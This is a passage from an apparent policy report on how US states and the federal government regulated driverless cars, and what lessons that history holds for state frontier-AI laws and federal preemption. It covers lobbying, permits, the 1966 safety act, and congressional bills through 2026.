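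Google had even more influence over the detailed rules. The DMV's staff had only months to write them and did not know the technology. David Estrada, a Google lawyer, went to the drafting meetings, and the department's head credited his suggestions with making the rules far shorter and less burdensome. Bryant Walker Smith described a session in which Google, rather than the DMV, answered the carmakers' suggestions. The finished rules still required two people in each test car and a bond of up to $3 million, which Google could afford more easily than a startup could.

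In Florida, the idea for a driverless-car bill came from a legislator, Jeff Brandes. He told a 2019 industry conference that he had watched a talk by Google's Sebastian Thrun "over and over" and decided to sponsor a bill (Scribner, 2019, *How Florida Hit the Gas on Self-Driving Car Development*). He had to call in a favor to find a sponsor in the state Senate. Google then brought its cars to Florida twice so that legislators could ride in them, which Brandes told Scribner "helped a lot". This is Brandes's own account, given to a sympathetic interviewer, but it suggests that Google could shape the debate without drafting a bill.

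In California, Google met state Senator Alex Padilla in January 2012, and he agreed to sponsor the driverless-car bill. Padilla used Nevada's law to persuade colleagues, who did not want a leading company to move jobs elsewhere. The carmakers opposed the bill because it did not protect them from lawsuits over Google equipment installed in their cars. Florida had given them that protection, but California's trial lawyers lobbied successfully against it.

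Howard Posner, who analyzed the bill for the Assembly Transportation Committee, recommended several changes in June 2012. The California Senate Rules Committee summarized the text that the Legislature passed two months later.

| Issue | Bill in June 2012 | Posner's recommendation | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with nobody inside | Banned until federal or state standards existed, with the ban ending in 2017 | Remove any path to approval | The DMV may approve them and add conditions |
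| Evidence before public use | Maker certifies that it has tested on public roads | Independent body sets the tests and judges the results | Maker's testing must satisfy the DMV |
| Data the car collects | No rule on telling buyers | Tell buyers | Maker must tell buyers in writing |

Posner told The Associated Press that Padilla refused to remove the path to driverless cars, "which in my mind meant Google was not willing to do that". Padilla said his office made the decisions. The governor signed the bill at Google's headquarters.

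The final act was nevertheless stricter than the June version. It still allowed for driverless cars, but Google had to convince a state agency that they were safe. Helping to start a law did not give Google control over the result, at least where other groups and skeptical staff took part.

### Michigan's reserved ride networks

Michigan's 2013 act allowed self-driving only for tests. In 2016 the state repealed that restriction and created the "SAVE project", in which a company offers the public rides in a self-driving fleet. According to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Autonomous and Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016), the company chooses the area, certifies its own compliance and notifies the state. The company needs no approval, but it must accept liability when its driving system is at fault.

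As first drafted, Michigan's bills would have expressly allowed only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" to run a network of driverless taxis. GM would have qualified, but Google and Uber would not, Smith wrote in Robohub's *Michigan's automated driving bills* (2016). The bills did not clearly prohibit other driverless taxis, but a company without express permission would have faced the uncertainty that Google had gone to Nevada to escape.

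After Google objected, legislators widened the definition. A technology company could now count as a manufacturer if it met three conditions:

- It had made self-driving cars in the United States that complied with federal safety standards.
- It had driven such cars on public roads for at least a million miles with a test driver.
- It had $10 million in insurance or an equivalent bond.

Google and Lyft supported the bills by September 20, 2016, but Fortune (2016) reported that Uber remained unhappy with the restriction. The mileage condition was not an obstacle for Google's project, which became Waymo that December and had more than 2.5 million test miles by early 2017. A startup with ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would need 1,000 days to qualify. The compromise admitted Google, the strongest objector, but left a barrier for smaller companies.

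GM then promoted the Michigan law elsewhere. Legislators in four states said its lobbyists had asked them to sponsor similar bills (Lowy, 2017, *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*). GM lobbyist Harry Lightsey denied that the company had urged anyone to introduce the bills, and argued that one unsafe operator could damage public acceptance of the technology. His concern was reasonable, but a safety test open to any company would have addressed it without excluding firms that did not build cars.

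Ford, Volvo, Uber, Lyft and Waymo opposed the bills through a coalition. Audi worried that the bills would exclude its partly automated cars, so carmakers were divided too. A state senator told Lowy that Arizona officials had invited the companies to discuss GM's proposal in January 2017, and that everyone except GM opposed it.

Lowy lists five contributions from GM to sponsors or their committees, totaling only $13,000. The prospect of jobs may have mattered more. Maryland's sponsor said he hoped GM would expand a plant near Baltimore, though he later clarified that the company had not explicitly promised to.

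WilmerHale (2017) found that by April 2017 only Michigan had enacted such a law, although legislators in at least six other states had introduced versions. Lowy reported that none of these bills included Michigan's compromise, but Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars* found a similar million-mile exception in the Illinois bill. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the companies' coalition objected to the original definition of a manufacturer in Georgia's bill. Waymo now operates in Atlanta.

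The SAVE section that the Michigan Legislature (2016) enacted was still in force, without amendment, in August 2025. It has done little to stop Waymo, which began driverless testing in Detroit in October 2026, according to *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026). Waymo has driven enough miles to meet the law's mileage requirement, and established carmakers build its vehicles, which may satisfy a separate provision for fleets that a manufacturer supplies. The director of a University of Michigan test center called the state's framework "very permissive" in Axios Detroit, though it is permissive only for companies that can meet the law's definition.

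Michigan's driverless-car law gave established companies a privilege, while the frontier-AI laws impose extra duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. It would be easier to repeat Michigan's mistake in an AI licensing law. If a state let only developers with long records of safe deployment release powerful models, the companies already in the market would qualify first.

### Bans on city rules

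Companies also lobbied against different rules in every city. Nevada and Texas barred local regulation of driverless cars in 2017, and Florida barred local taxes and other requirements in 2019. A car that crosses several city limits in an hour cannot easily switch rules at each one, so there is a good case for statewide standards on how it drives.

Until the end of 2022, Michigan's narrower ban stopped cities from regulating the new ride networks or charging them fees. The expiry date gave cities a chance to act after they had seen the cars, but according to Populer, Detroit still has no rules of its own for these companies.

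California's Vehicle Code already prevents cities from adding traffic rules unless state law allows them, so the state did not need a special ban on local rules. San Francisco could therefore object to robotaxis but could not limit their number or hours. In August 2023, state regulators expanded the service over the city's objections. The city went to court that December over Waymo's approval, but Waymo kept operating. A state bill to give cities some control failed in 2024.

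San Francisco had more power over its own property. Waymo needed the city's permission to serve San Francisco International Airport, which the city owns, and received a permit in September 2025. The city also decided when Waymo could use the part of Market Street that is closed to private cars. These powers let the city negotiate over those places, but not over problems elsewhere, such as a car blocking a fire engine.

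Illinois's AI act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, and California also bars local rules, while New York's law does not address local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Cities lose less by being unable to regulate frontier models than they did with driverless cars, because a city like Chicago has no special knowledge of how a developer trains a model, whereas San Francisco's firefighters knew about stalled robotaxis before the DMV did. A city may still be the first to learn about AI failures in its own hospitals or police department, so the state should give it a way to report them and a right to a reply.

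### Whether strict rules drive companies away

Uber's move from San Francisco to Arizona in 2016 is the best-known example of a company leaving a strict state. It supports the argument that regulation sends investment elsewhere, but one departure is weak evidence of where the industry settled.

*The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) surveys state laws passed from 2010 to 2023. It describes the northeastern states as cautious, Texas and Florida as permissive, and California as a clear policy leader. It also argues that competition between states helps companies obtain favorable rules.

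The survey compares laws, so it cannot show whether the laws moved companies. It also appears to contain errors. For example, it credits New York with repealing a duty to notify the legislature of driverless applications, which matches California's SB 145. It also credits New York with a pilot for cars without steering wheels that closely resembles the one in Contra Costa County.

Official mileage figures do not allow a fair comparison either, because California requires companies to report their miles but Arizona and Texas generally have not. Federal crash reports cover every state, so they roughly indicate how much self-driving cars operate in each. The table uses the California Assembly Transportation Committee's totals for 2021 to June 2026, along with population estimates for 2024.

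| State | Main state requirement for driverless service | Reported crashes | Crashes per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV permit, plus the utilities commission's permission to carry paying passengers | 1,352 | 34 |
| Arizona | Written statement of compliance | 435 | 57 |
| Texas | Insurance, registration and basic equipment until the 2025 law | 237 | 8 |

These figures suggest that California has had the most activity, but Arizona has had more for its size. They are a rough measure of activity, not safety. Texas had a very light law from 2017 and still had much less activity than California, so light rules alone did not attract the industry.

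Waymo's services show a similar pattern. By late 2025 it was running driverless trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Atlanta and Austin, according to CBS News' *Waymo introducing its autonomous ride service to Detroit in coming weeks*. Axios' *Waymo's Detroit rollout raises oversight questions* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, Waymo had recently added four cities in Texas and Florida. Florida had required no permit for years, yet Waymo opened there well after it was established in California.

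California's market and workforce help to explain why companies tested driverless cars there despite its stricter rules. The state has about 39 million people, several large cities and many wealthy customers, and Google's engineers already worked there. A company can save time by testing close to its engineers, even if it must fill in more forms. The rules may still have reduced activity in California, and these advantages could hide that effect.

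There is some evidence that stricter state rules can delay driverless services. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, but did not get permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. Part of the gap is because San Francisco's streets are harder to drive. Tesla offers a closer comparison because it used similar cars in Texas and California. In 2025 it carried passengers in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat, while in the Bay Area it kept an employee at the wheel.

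Trucks are the clearest case of lost activity. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, a year before California's DMV let anyone test a heavy self-driving truck. But California had banned these trucks outright, so companies could not comply however much they spent. By October 2026, Aurora was among the truck developers with California testing permits. Strict permit conditions mostly delayed companies rather than keeping them away as the ban had.

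Nevada gained little from being first. Hyundai-owned Motional began serving Uber customers in Las Vegas with driverless cars only in December 2026 (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). Other self-driving cars were already there, but Motional's launch came more than 15 years after Goldwater promoted the law as economic development.

A strict state can also affect service elsewhere. Weaver (2026) reported in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market in November 2026 after two traffic incidents prompted California regulators to step in.

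AI developers would find it harder than driverless-car companies did to avoid a strict state's law. Uber could move a few test cars to Arizona, but an AI company that moved its offices out of California would still have to follow the state's law if it offered its models there. To avoid the laws of California, New York and Illinois, it would have to give up about 72 million potential users, roughly a fifth of the country's population. Threats to relocate therefore deserve more skepticism from legislators regulating AI than they did from Padilla's colleagues.

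### Texas adds a state authorization

Carmakers opposed an early Texas bill because they feared that state-specific standards would limit development. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Google Now Opposes State Automated Vehicle Legislation?* reports that their spokesman said legislation was unnecessary. State officials thought testing was probably legal already. Where officials took testing to be legal because no law prohibited it, companies had less reason to ask for a statute.

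A 2017 Texas law let a car operate without a human if it could obey traffic law, met federal requirements, carried insurance and had a data recorder. The law prevented state agencies and cities from adding rules. This suited companies that wanted to start quickly, but it left officials with little power to restrict an operator whose cars caused trouble.

Texas tightened its rules in June 2025 with Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies to get authorization from the state's DMV before they use driverless vehicles commercially. Companies must certify their compliance and provide a plan for police and fire crews, and the department can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorization. The state still bars cities from regulating driverless vehicles.

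Texas revised its policy of letting companies operate without state permission, though the new system still relies mainly on self-certification. It has no equivalent of California's requirement of 50,000 miles per testing stage, but it copied the most useful part of California's system, an official who can withdraw permission. Tesla started its Austin service two days after the governor signed the law, before the new requirements applied.

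Driverless trucks have brought organized labor into the debate. The industry argues that the trucks will save lives and ease a driver shortage, while critics fear crashes and lost jobs. In August 2026, Teamsters California, a union organization whose members include truck drivers, sued the California DMV over its new rules (Jenkins, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). California's legislature had passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a person in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both.

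The Teamsters have an interest in protecting drivers' jobs and Aurora has an interest in replacing drivers, but either side may still be right about safety. Their dispute gives officials well-informed arguments from both sides, which Nevada's DMV lacked when Google helped write its rules.

### AI companies and the state bills

AI companies disagreed publicly over SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes and later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

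The amendments show that Anthropic's expertise could shape legislation, and that its influence could weaken the state's oversight. Legislators dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and limited the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had made a serious argument that early, detailed rules from an inexperienced agency could do more harm than good. But without a new agency, California also had fewer people who could learn enough to challenge a developer.

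Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the lighter successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. OpenAI had urged California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of imposing separate state duties. The final act recognizes equivalent federal standards for incident reporting, though OpenAI's request may not be the reason.

In New York, companies had a chance to influence the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it, because Governor Hochul negotiated amendments before signing. The amended act followed California's text and dropped the ban on releases that created an unreasonable risk. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it while asking for a federal law.

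Other AI investors took a harder line. The backers of Leading the Future, a political group, include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group raised more than $100 million, compared with GM's $13,000, and made the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

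MultiState reports that OpenAI endorsed the template shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, an approach the company called "reverse federalism". Illinois added to the template a yearly audit that advocates had failed to get in the other two states. When Massachusetts considered a stricter addition, reviews every 120 days, OpenAI warned of confusion.

This convergence gives companies a strong argument against correcting a shared mistake, since the first state to correct it will make the rules less uniform. For example, a state would have to depart from the template to require reports of stolen model weights even if the theft had not yet hurt anyone.

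### Capture and expertise

"Regulatory capture" occurs when officials come to serve the industry they regulate. GM's campaign for the Michigan law looks like an attempt at this, because the proposed definition excluded competitors regardless of whether their cars were safe. Google's work in Nevada is harder to judge. The DMV needed help, and Google knew more about the cars than almost anyone, but it also benefited from the shorter rules it suggested.

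Regulators cannot write a useful test for a driving system or a frontier model without learning how it fails, and they need companies' knowledge to learn that. Industry influence is most dangerous when the company that supplies the facts also chooses the remedy and nobody else knows enough to object.

Competition between companies provides some protection against industry influence. Waymo and Uber had good reasons to expose GM's restrictive definition, and Arizona officials heard all three companies in one meeting. This protection weakens when companies share an interest. No company had a reason to defend California's 180-day wait, and manufacturers collectively opposed broader disengagement reports in 2026. The early split between AI companies over SB 1047 gave legislators competing technical advice, which they may lose if the companies now unite behind one template.

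States can get expertise from sources other than the industry. In 2012, Posner suggested that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, or the state highway patrol could evaluate driverless cars. The 2025 expert report on AI that Newsom commissioned before SB 53 passed served a similar purpose. Outside experts may also have ties to the industry, but they can disclose those ties and answer questions in public.

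Legislatures could also require companies to publish any bill text they propose. In 2017, the public learned of GM's approach to the sponsors mainly because the sponsors told reporters. A public record would let competitors, unions and safety researchers examine a definition before it became law, when changing it would require only an amendment to the bill.

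## Federal and state power over driverless cars

Companies that disliked separate rules in each state could also ask Congress for a single national law. Congress has considered several such bills since 2017 but passed none, so federal power over driverless cars still comes mainly from a 1966 act.

### The 1966 act and the lawsuits it saved

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act lets the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles. Once a federal standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if the two are identical. For example, a state cannot hold carmakers to a stricter or looser brake standard than the federal one. Where no federal standard exists, this clause does not stop states from setting their own.

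Another clause protects lawsuits under the common law, the rules that judges have built up through their decisions. It provides that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". The two clauses are in tension because if juries keep awarding damages against a carmaker for leaving out a device, the carmaker will have to fit it, much as it would under a state order.

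The Supreme Court dealt with this tension in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). A driver who had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda sued because the car had no airbag. The federal standard at the time required automatic protection in a growing share of new cars but let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices, such as automatic seat belts. The Court ruled 5–4 for Honda. It held that the preemption clause did not cover lawsuits, because otherwise the clause preserving such lawsuits would have had little effect. But it also held that a lawsuit could still fail if it obstructed a federal goal. This one did, because the Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of devices, and a duty to put an airbag in every car would have prevented that mix.

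*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked similar but came out the other way, without a dissent. A minivan passenger had died in an inner rear seat that had only a lap belt. The federal standard let carmakers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that position. This time the department had offered the choice mainly because it doubted that the better belt was worth its cost, not because it wanted variety for its own sake, so the lawsuit could go ahead.

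If NHTSA someday let developers choose between laser sensors and cameras, and a pedestrian injured by a camera-only car argued that it should have had lasers, the result under these two cases would depend on why NHTSA had allowed the choice. No such standard exists now, and in *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995) the Court allowed lawsuits over missing antilock truck brakes because no federal standard on them was in force.

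### When the vehicle is the driver

The 1966 act works well when a state regulates the person and NHTSA regulates the machine. In February 2016, NHTSA told Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" when applying several federal standards to a car without ordinary controls. This made sense for standards that mention a driver, but it blurred the line between the person and the machine.

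School buses show how much federal and state roles overlap. A state law requiring drivers to stop for a school bus is an ordinary traffic rule, while a requirement that a car detect a stopped bus from 100 meters away would be a performance standard. But a driverless car cannot obey the traffic rule unless its sensors and software can do something like what the performance standard would require. In practice, Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

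California's 2012 act dealt with the overlap by deferring to federal regulations in advance. Under the California Legislature's text, NHTSA's regulations "shall supersede the provisions of this division when found to be in conflict with ...". This wording makes it unclear what must conflict with what, but the bill's official summary gives the sensible reading, that federal regulations override state ones.

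The Constitution already makes federal law override conflicting state law, so the clause added little. Because the clause mentions only regulations, NHTSA's advice to states did not override any state law. NHTSA has never issued a standard for how well a driving system must drive, so the clause has not been used on that central question.

### Federal advice from 2013 to 2017

In its first policy statement on automated vehicles, in May 2013, NHTSA advised states to allow testing of self-driving cars but not yet public use. It also recommended special training for test drivers. Nevada, Florida and California had already passed laws that went further, and did not have to change them.

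The Department of Transportation's September 2016 policy asked companies to send NHTSA a letter covering 15 safety topics. It proposed that states keep control of licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law but leave regulation of driving systems' performance to the federal government. It also suggested that NHTSA might approve driverless cars before companies could sell them, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. That would have replaced self-certification for these cars, and Congress would have had to give NHTSA the power to do it.

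A year later, under a new administration, the department dropped the approval idea. In its September 2017 guidance, it cut the topics to 12, stressed that companies did not have to submit anything or wait before testing or deployment, and urged states not to turn the guidance into law. California's DMV had planned to do that in its 2016 draft.

The federal government asked states to leave performance requirements to NHTSA, but NHTSA set none for automated driving systems. In a state that followed this advice, no government agency would have checked whether a driverless car could drive competently before it reached the road, although NHTSA could still investigate defects and order recalls afterward.

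### The bills of 2017

Congress tried to settle the division of power with two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act in the House and the AV START Act in the Senate.

| | SELF DRIVE Act (House) | AV START Act (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Rules on the design, construction or performance of driving systems, unless identical to a federal standard | Rules on design, construction or performance within nine safety topics |
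| What companies would do instead | Send safety assessments, then certify safety under a rule due within 24 months | Send a safety report on the nine topics |
| Federal approval before sale | No | No |
| Exempt cars allowed per manufacturer each year | 25,000, rising to 100,000 | 15,000, rising to 80,000 |
| Heavy trucks | Not covered | Not covered |
| Furthest vote | Passed the House by voice vote, September 6, 2017 | Passed committee by voice vote, October 4, 2017 |

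The exemptions were for cars that did not meet every federal standard, such as cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal. NHTSA could exempt only 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer, and that limit still applies. A company that added self-driving equipment to an ordinary car that met the standards did not need an exemption.

States would have kept their power over licensing, registration, insurance and traffic, and injured people could still have sued. But the House bill would have barred states from using those powers to unreasonably restrict design or performance. Courts would have had to decide whether a permit like California's was a form of licensing or, in effect, a performance standard.

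The 2017 bills also reversed the order set by the 1966 act, under which a state loses its power over an aspect of performance when a federal standard takes effect. The bills would have displaced state rules first and left NHTSA to write standards later, with no guarantee that it would finish on time. California's DMV missed its own deadline for driverless-car rules by more than three years.

The House committee had approved its bill 54 to 0, so the opposition mattered most in the Senate. Safety groups, trial lawyers, unions and insurers objected, and some warned that the public would become crash test dummies. Trial lawyers also wanted a guarantee that companies could not force injured passengers into private arbitration. In March 2018, five Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein of California, wrote a letter calling for stronger safety protections before Congress removed state ones.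 That same month, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which made it harder to argue that existing safeguards were enough.

Senate leaders did not set aside time for a full debate, so the sponsors needed nearly unanimous agreement. They tried to attach the bill to larger legislation, but their last attempt failed in December 2018. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

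### The revived bill

Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released a new draft bill in January 2026. It would require a manufacturer to complete a safety case for each version of its driving system and give it to NHTSA on request, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA would have to write a standard for safety cases by September 30, 2027, but the manufacturer would certify its own case without needing approval.

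In return, a state could not prohibit a company with a safety case from making or selling its cars. Sidley points out that this wording may leave states free to regulate cars already in use, for example by revoking an operating license. California requires a deployment permit both to sell a driverless car and to charge for rides in one. Its ban on sales without a permit would be vulnerable to preemption, but the state might still be able to order a company to halve its robotaxi fleet.

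The draft would also have replaced the federal crash-reporting order with a national database and barred states from requiring crash reports that the database already covered. That might block California's plan to keep collecting crash reports if NHTSA withdraws its order. California might still be able to collect reports of stalled cars, since a car that stops in traffic has not crashed. At the January hearing, Representative Lori Trahan said Congress needed more data on such stops, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

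Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the hearing that companies would not have to submit safety cases routinely. This is a serious weakness because a company could put a car on the road before anyone at NHTSA had read its safety case, and NHTSA might ask for it only after a crash. California's 2026 rules at least require companies to submit a description of the safety case with their application.

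Latta introduced the bill on February 5. Five days later, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Dingell, who had withdrawn her sponsorship, voted no but still expected the parties to agree eventually. The objections were much the same as in 2018. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo and carmakers supported the bill and unions opposed it.

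### Trucks and the surface transport bill

Legislation on driverless trucks, which the 2017 bills left out, has since advanced further in Congress than legislation on driverless cars. On May 22, 2026, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill that includes a section on driverless trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), a June summary from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the bill's contents. Despite the title, only the committee had passed the bill at that point.

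The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a driverless truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. A person would have to be on board any truck carrying hazardous materials that require warning signs and any vehicle that mainly carries children. Time spent monitoring a driverless truck remotely would count as driving time, and remote monitors would have to be in the United States, whereas California's rules let companies employ them abroad.

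According to Peters and colleagues, the bill clarifies that existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws also covers driverless trucks. The Secretary of Transportation can already block a state rule stricter than the federal one if it has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. A truck company could try to use this power against California's requirement of 500,000 test miles per stage. The state may struggle to defend that number, because driving 500,000 miles without incident is little evidence of how often fatal crashes would occur.

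The full House never voted on the bill. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, wrote in November that a vote was unlikely before the new Congress begins in January. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the committee then, wants to start from the bill's text. Davis, who works for a group that campaigns for different transport priorities, would prefer that he start over. Congress has meanwhile extended the existing transport programs to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*).

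### NHTSA's rulemaking and the national strategy

NHTSA could displace some state rules without a new act of Congress. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that the agency was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wanted to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency planned to begin by asking the public and companies which "behavioral competencies" a car should have and how to test them.

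If NHTSA adopts a formal standard, such as one for responding to school buses, the 1966 act will probably prevent California from enforcing a different standard on the same point. The act's effect on a general permit is less certain. The DMV could argue that it was judging whether a company was fit to run a fleet, while the company could reply that "unreasonable risk" is a performance standard.

The 1966 act requires federal standards to be objective, and Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a car complies. Objective standards protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but when the tests are fixed and repeatable, companies also know exactly which situations to prepare for. A safety case can cover situations that no test includes, but its terms are vaguer. Sidley doubts that words such as "appropriately" in the January draft would be objective enough for the act.

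NHTSA is also removing requirements written for human drivers. In June it proposed to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will drive, which would help Tesla introduce a robotaxi without ordinary controls. The proposal goes much further than California's old list of switches and pedals, which companies must still certify.

On July 30, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to develop performance standards. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) notes that Congress would have to act before any preemption of state law. That is true of standards a consortium writes, but a standard NHTSA adopts through formal rulemaking can preempt state law under the 1966 act.

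The department followed with its national strategy on September 3, promising the first federal standards for driving competence, fewer barriers to deployment and easier travel across state lines (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). The strategy is guidance and creates no binding duties (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Duffy also asked for a voluntary pilot program "with preemptive authority". A company that joined could presumably escape some state rules in exchange for duties such as sharing data and running a formal safety management system.

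| Measure | Effect on state power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Would stop states from blocking sales of cars with a safety case | Through subcommittee, but left out of the transport bill |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Would confirm that federal preemption covers driverless trucks | Through committee, with no vote by the full House |
| NHTSA competency standards | Would displace different state standards on the same points | Early work, with a target of January 2029 |
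| National strategy | None by itself | Published September 3 |

Both bills lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Whether the failure cost lives

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of R Street argue that the defeat of the 2017 bills was a deadly mistake. They cite more than 278,000 traffic deaths from 2018 to 2024. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all of them, but think that introducing driverless cars sooner and in more places would have saved many lives. They call these losses an "invisible graveyard" because people notice the deaths a new technology causes but can't identify the people it would have saved.

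The argument depends on driverless cars being safer than human drivers, and Waymo now has good evidence that its cars are. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team from Waymo, compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from its federal reports and matched the human figures to the same places and types of road. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. At intersections, its rate of injury crashes with other vehicles was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

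Waymo employees did this research. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, so the human injury rate is partly an estimate. The airbag comparison is less affected by underreporting, and it also favored Waymo by a wide margin. In a 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Both studies cover only Waymo, and too few miles to measure death rates.

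It is far more doubtful that the bills would have put many safe driverless cars on the road by 2024. Waymo did not reach its first million miles with nobody at the wheel until January 2023. The table shows estimates of how many lives driverless cars could have saved. They are based on the death rate with human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and assume that driverless cars prevent 80% of those deaths, a figure that nobody has established.

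| Case | Driverless miles | Deaths expected with human drivers | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to January 2023 | 1 million | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Waymo to January 2025 | 56.7 million | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| One manufacturer using the House bill's full allowance for four years | 27.5 billion | 300 | 240 |

The last case is deliberately generous, since no company was close to building fleets of the size it assumes. In it, the manufacturer puts 25,000 exempt cars on the road at the start of the first year, adds 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the next two, and drives each car 50,000 miles a year. Ten such manufacturers would have prevented about 2,400 deaths, under 1% of the number that Frazier and Thierer cite.

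The main limit on driverless cars in those years seems to have been the technology rather than the law. Arizona required no special permit, yet Waymo opened its driverless service to the public there only in 2020. California's driverless rules were in force long before any company obtained a deployment permit. Frazier and Thierer write that just 10 cities have authorized driverless cars, but they seem to be counting places with service, since Texas and Florida allow the cars statewide.

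Law did hold back some designs. In 2022, GM asked NHTSA to exempt the Origin, a Cruise vehicle without a steering wheel. NHTSA still had not decided when GM gave up on the vehicle in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. A higher limit on exemptions would not have made NHTSA answer sooner, though a clear instruction from Congress might have. California's ban on heavy driverless trucks was also a barrier, but the 2017 bills did not cover trucks.

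A better case for speed is that cars improve with experience, so starting early saves lives later. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modeled this and found that allowing driverless cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over the following decades than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The result assumes cars that are already safer than human drivers, and in 2018 nobody could show that theirs were. Uber's fleet had driven only a few million miles when one of its cars killed someone, and human drivers average well under one death over that distance.

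Delay would lead to more deaths today. If driverless fleets could drive 10 billion miles a year at the assumed level of safety, each year of delay would result in about 87 additional deaths. That is a good reason to remove rules that block proven cars, but it does not justify treating an untested company's cars as if they were Waymo's.

### State rules in the federal gap

Frazier and Thierer consider the preemption in the 2017 bills minimal because it covered "only" design, construction and performance. States could still have regulated the driver of an ordinary car, but how a driverless car drives is part of its performance, so the bills could have preempted most of what California's DMV examines.

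Supporters of state power reply that someone had to act while NHTSA had no competence standard. In written testimony in January, Brooks (2026) called the federal authority claimed in the SELF DRIVE draft "broad and unnecessary". California's record partly supports him. The state's DMV suspended Cruise about three weeks after the company's October 2023 crash, while NHTSA's consent order took almost a year. However, Cruise had recalled its cars nationwide long before the order.

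Emergency scenes are a more recent example. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about cars that get in the way of first responders, and Morrison called the interference "not acceptable". By then, California's AB 1777 already imposed a binding two-minute limit for directing cars away from an emergency area.

But only some states chose to write their own rules. Arizona, for example, had not asked Uber for a safety plan before the 2018 crash. A federal minimum standard could have required such a plan in every state while leaving California free to demand more. The SELF DRIVE and AV START bills would instead have limited what the stricter states could require.

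## Federal preemption of state frontier-AI laws

In 2017, six years after Nevada's law, the House of Representatives first voted to limit state rules on driverless cars. It acted sooner on AI, voting in May 2025 to stop states from regulating it, four months before California enacted SB 53. By early December 2026, neither that proposal nor any later one had become law.

### The 2025 moratorium

The House's proposed moratorium would have kept states and cities from enforcing almost any rule on AI for ten years, as Bullock explains in *AI Federalism* (2025). Republicans put it in a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Its supporters then renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, cut it to five years and tied it to new federal broadband money. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

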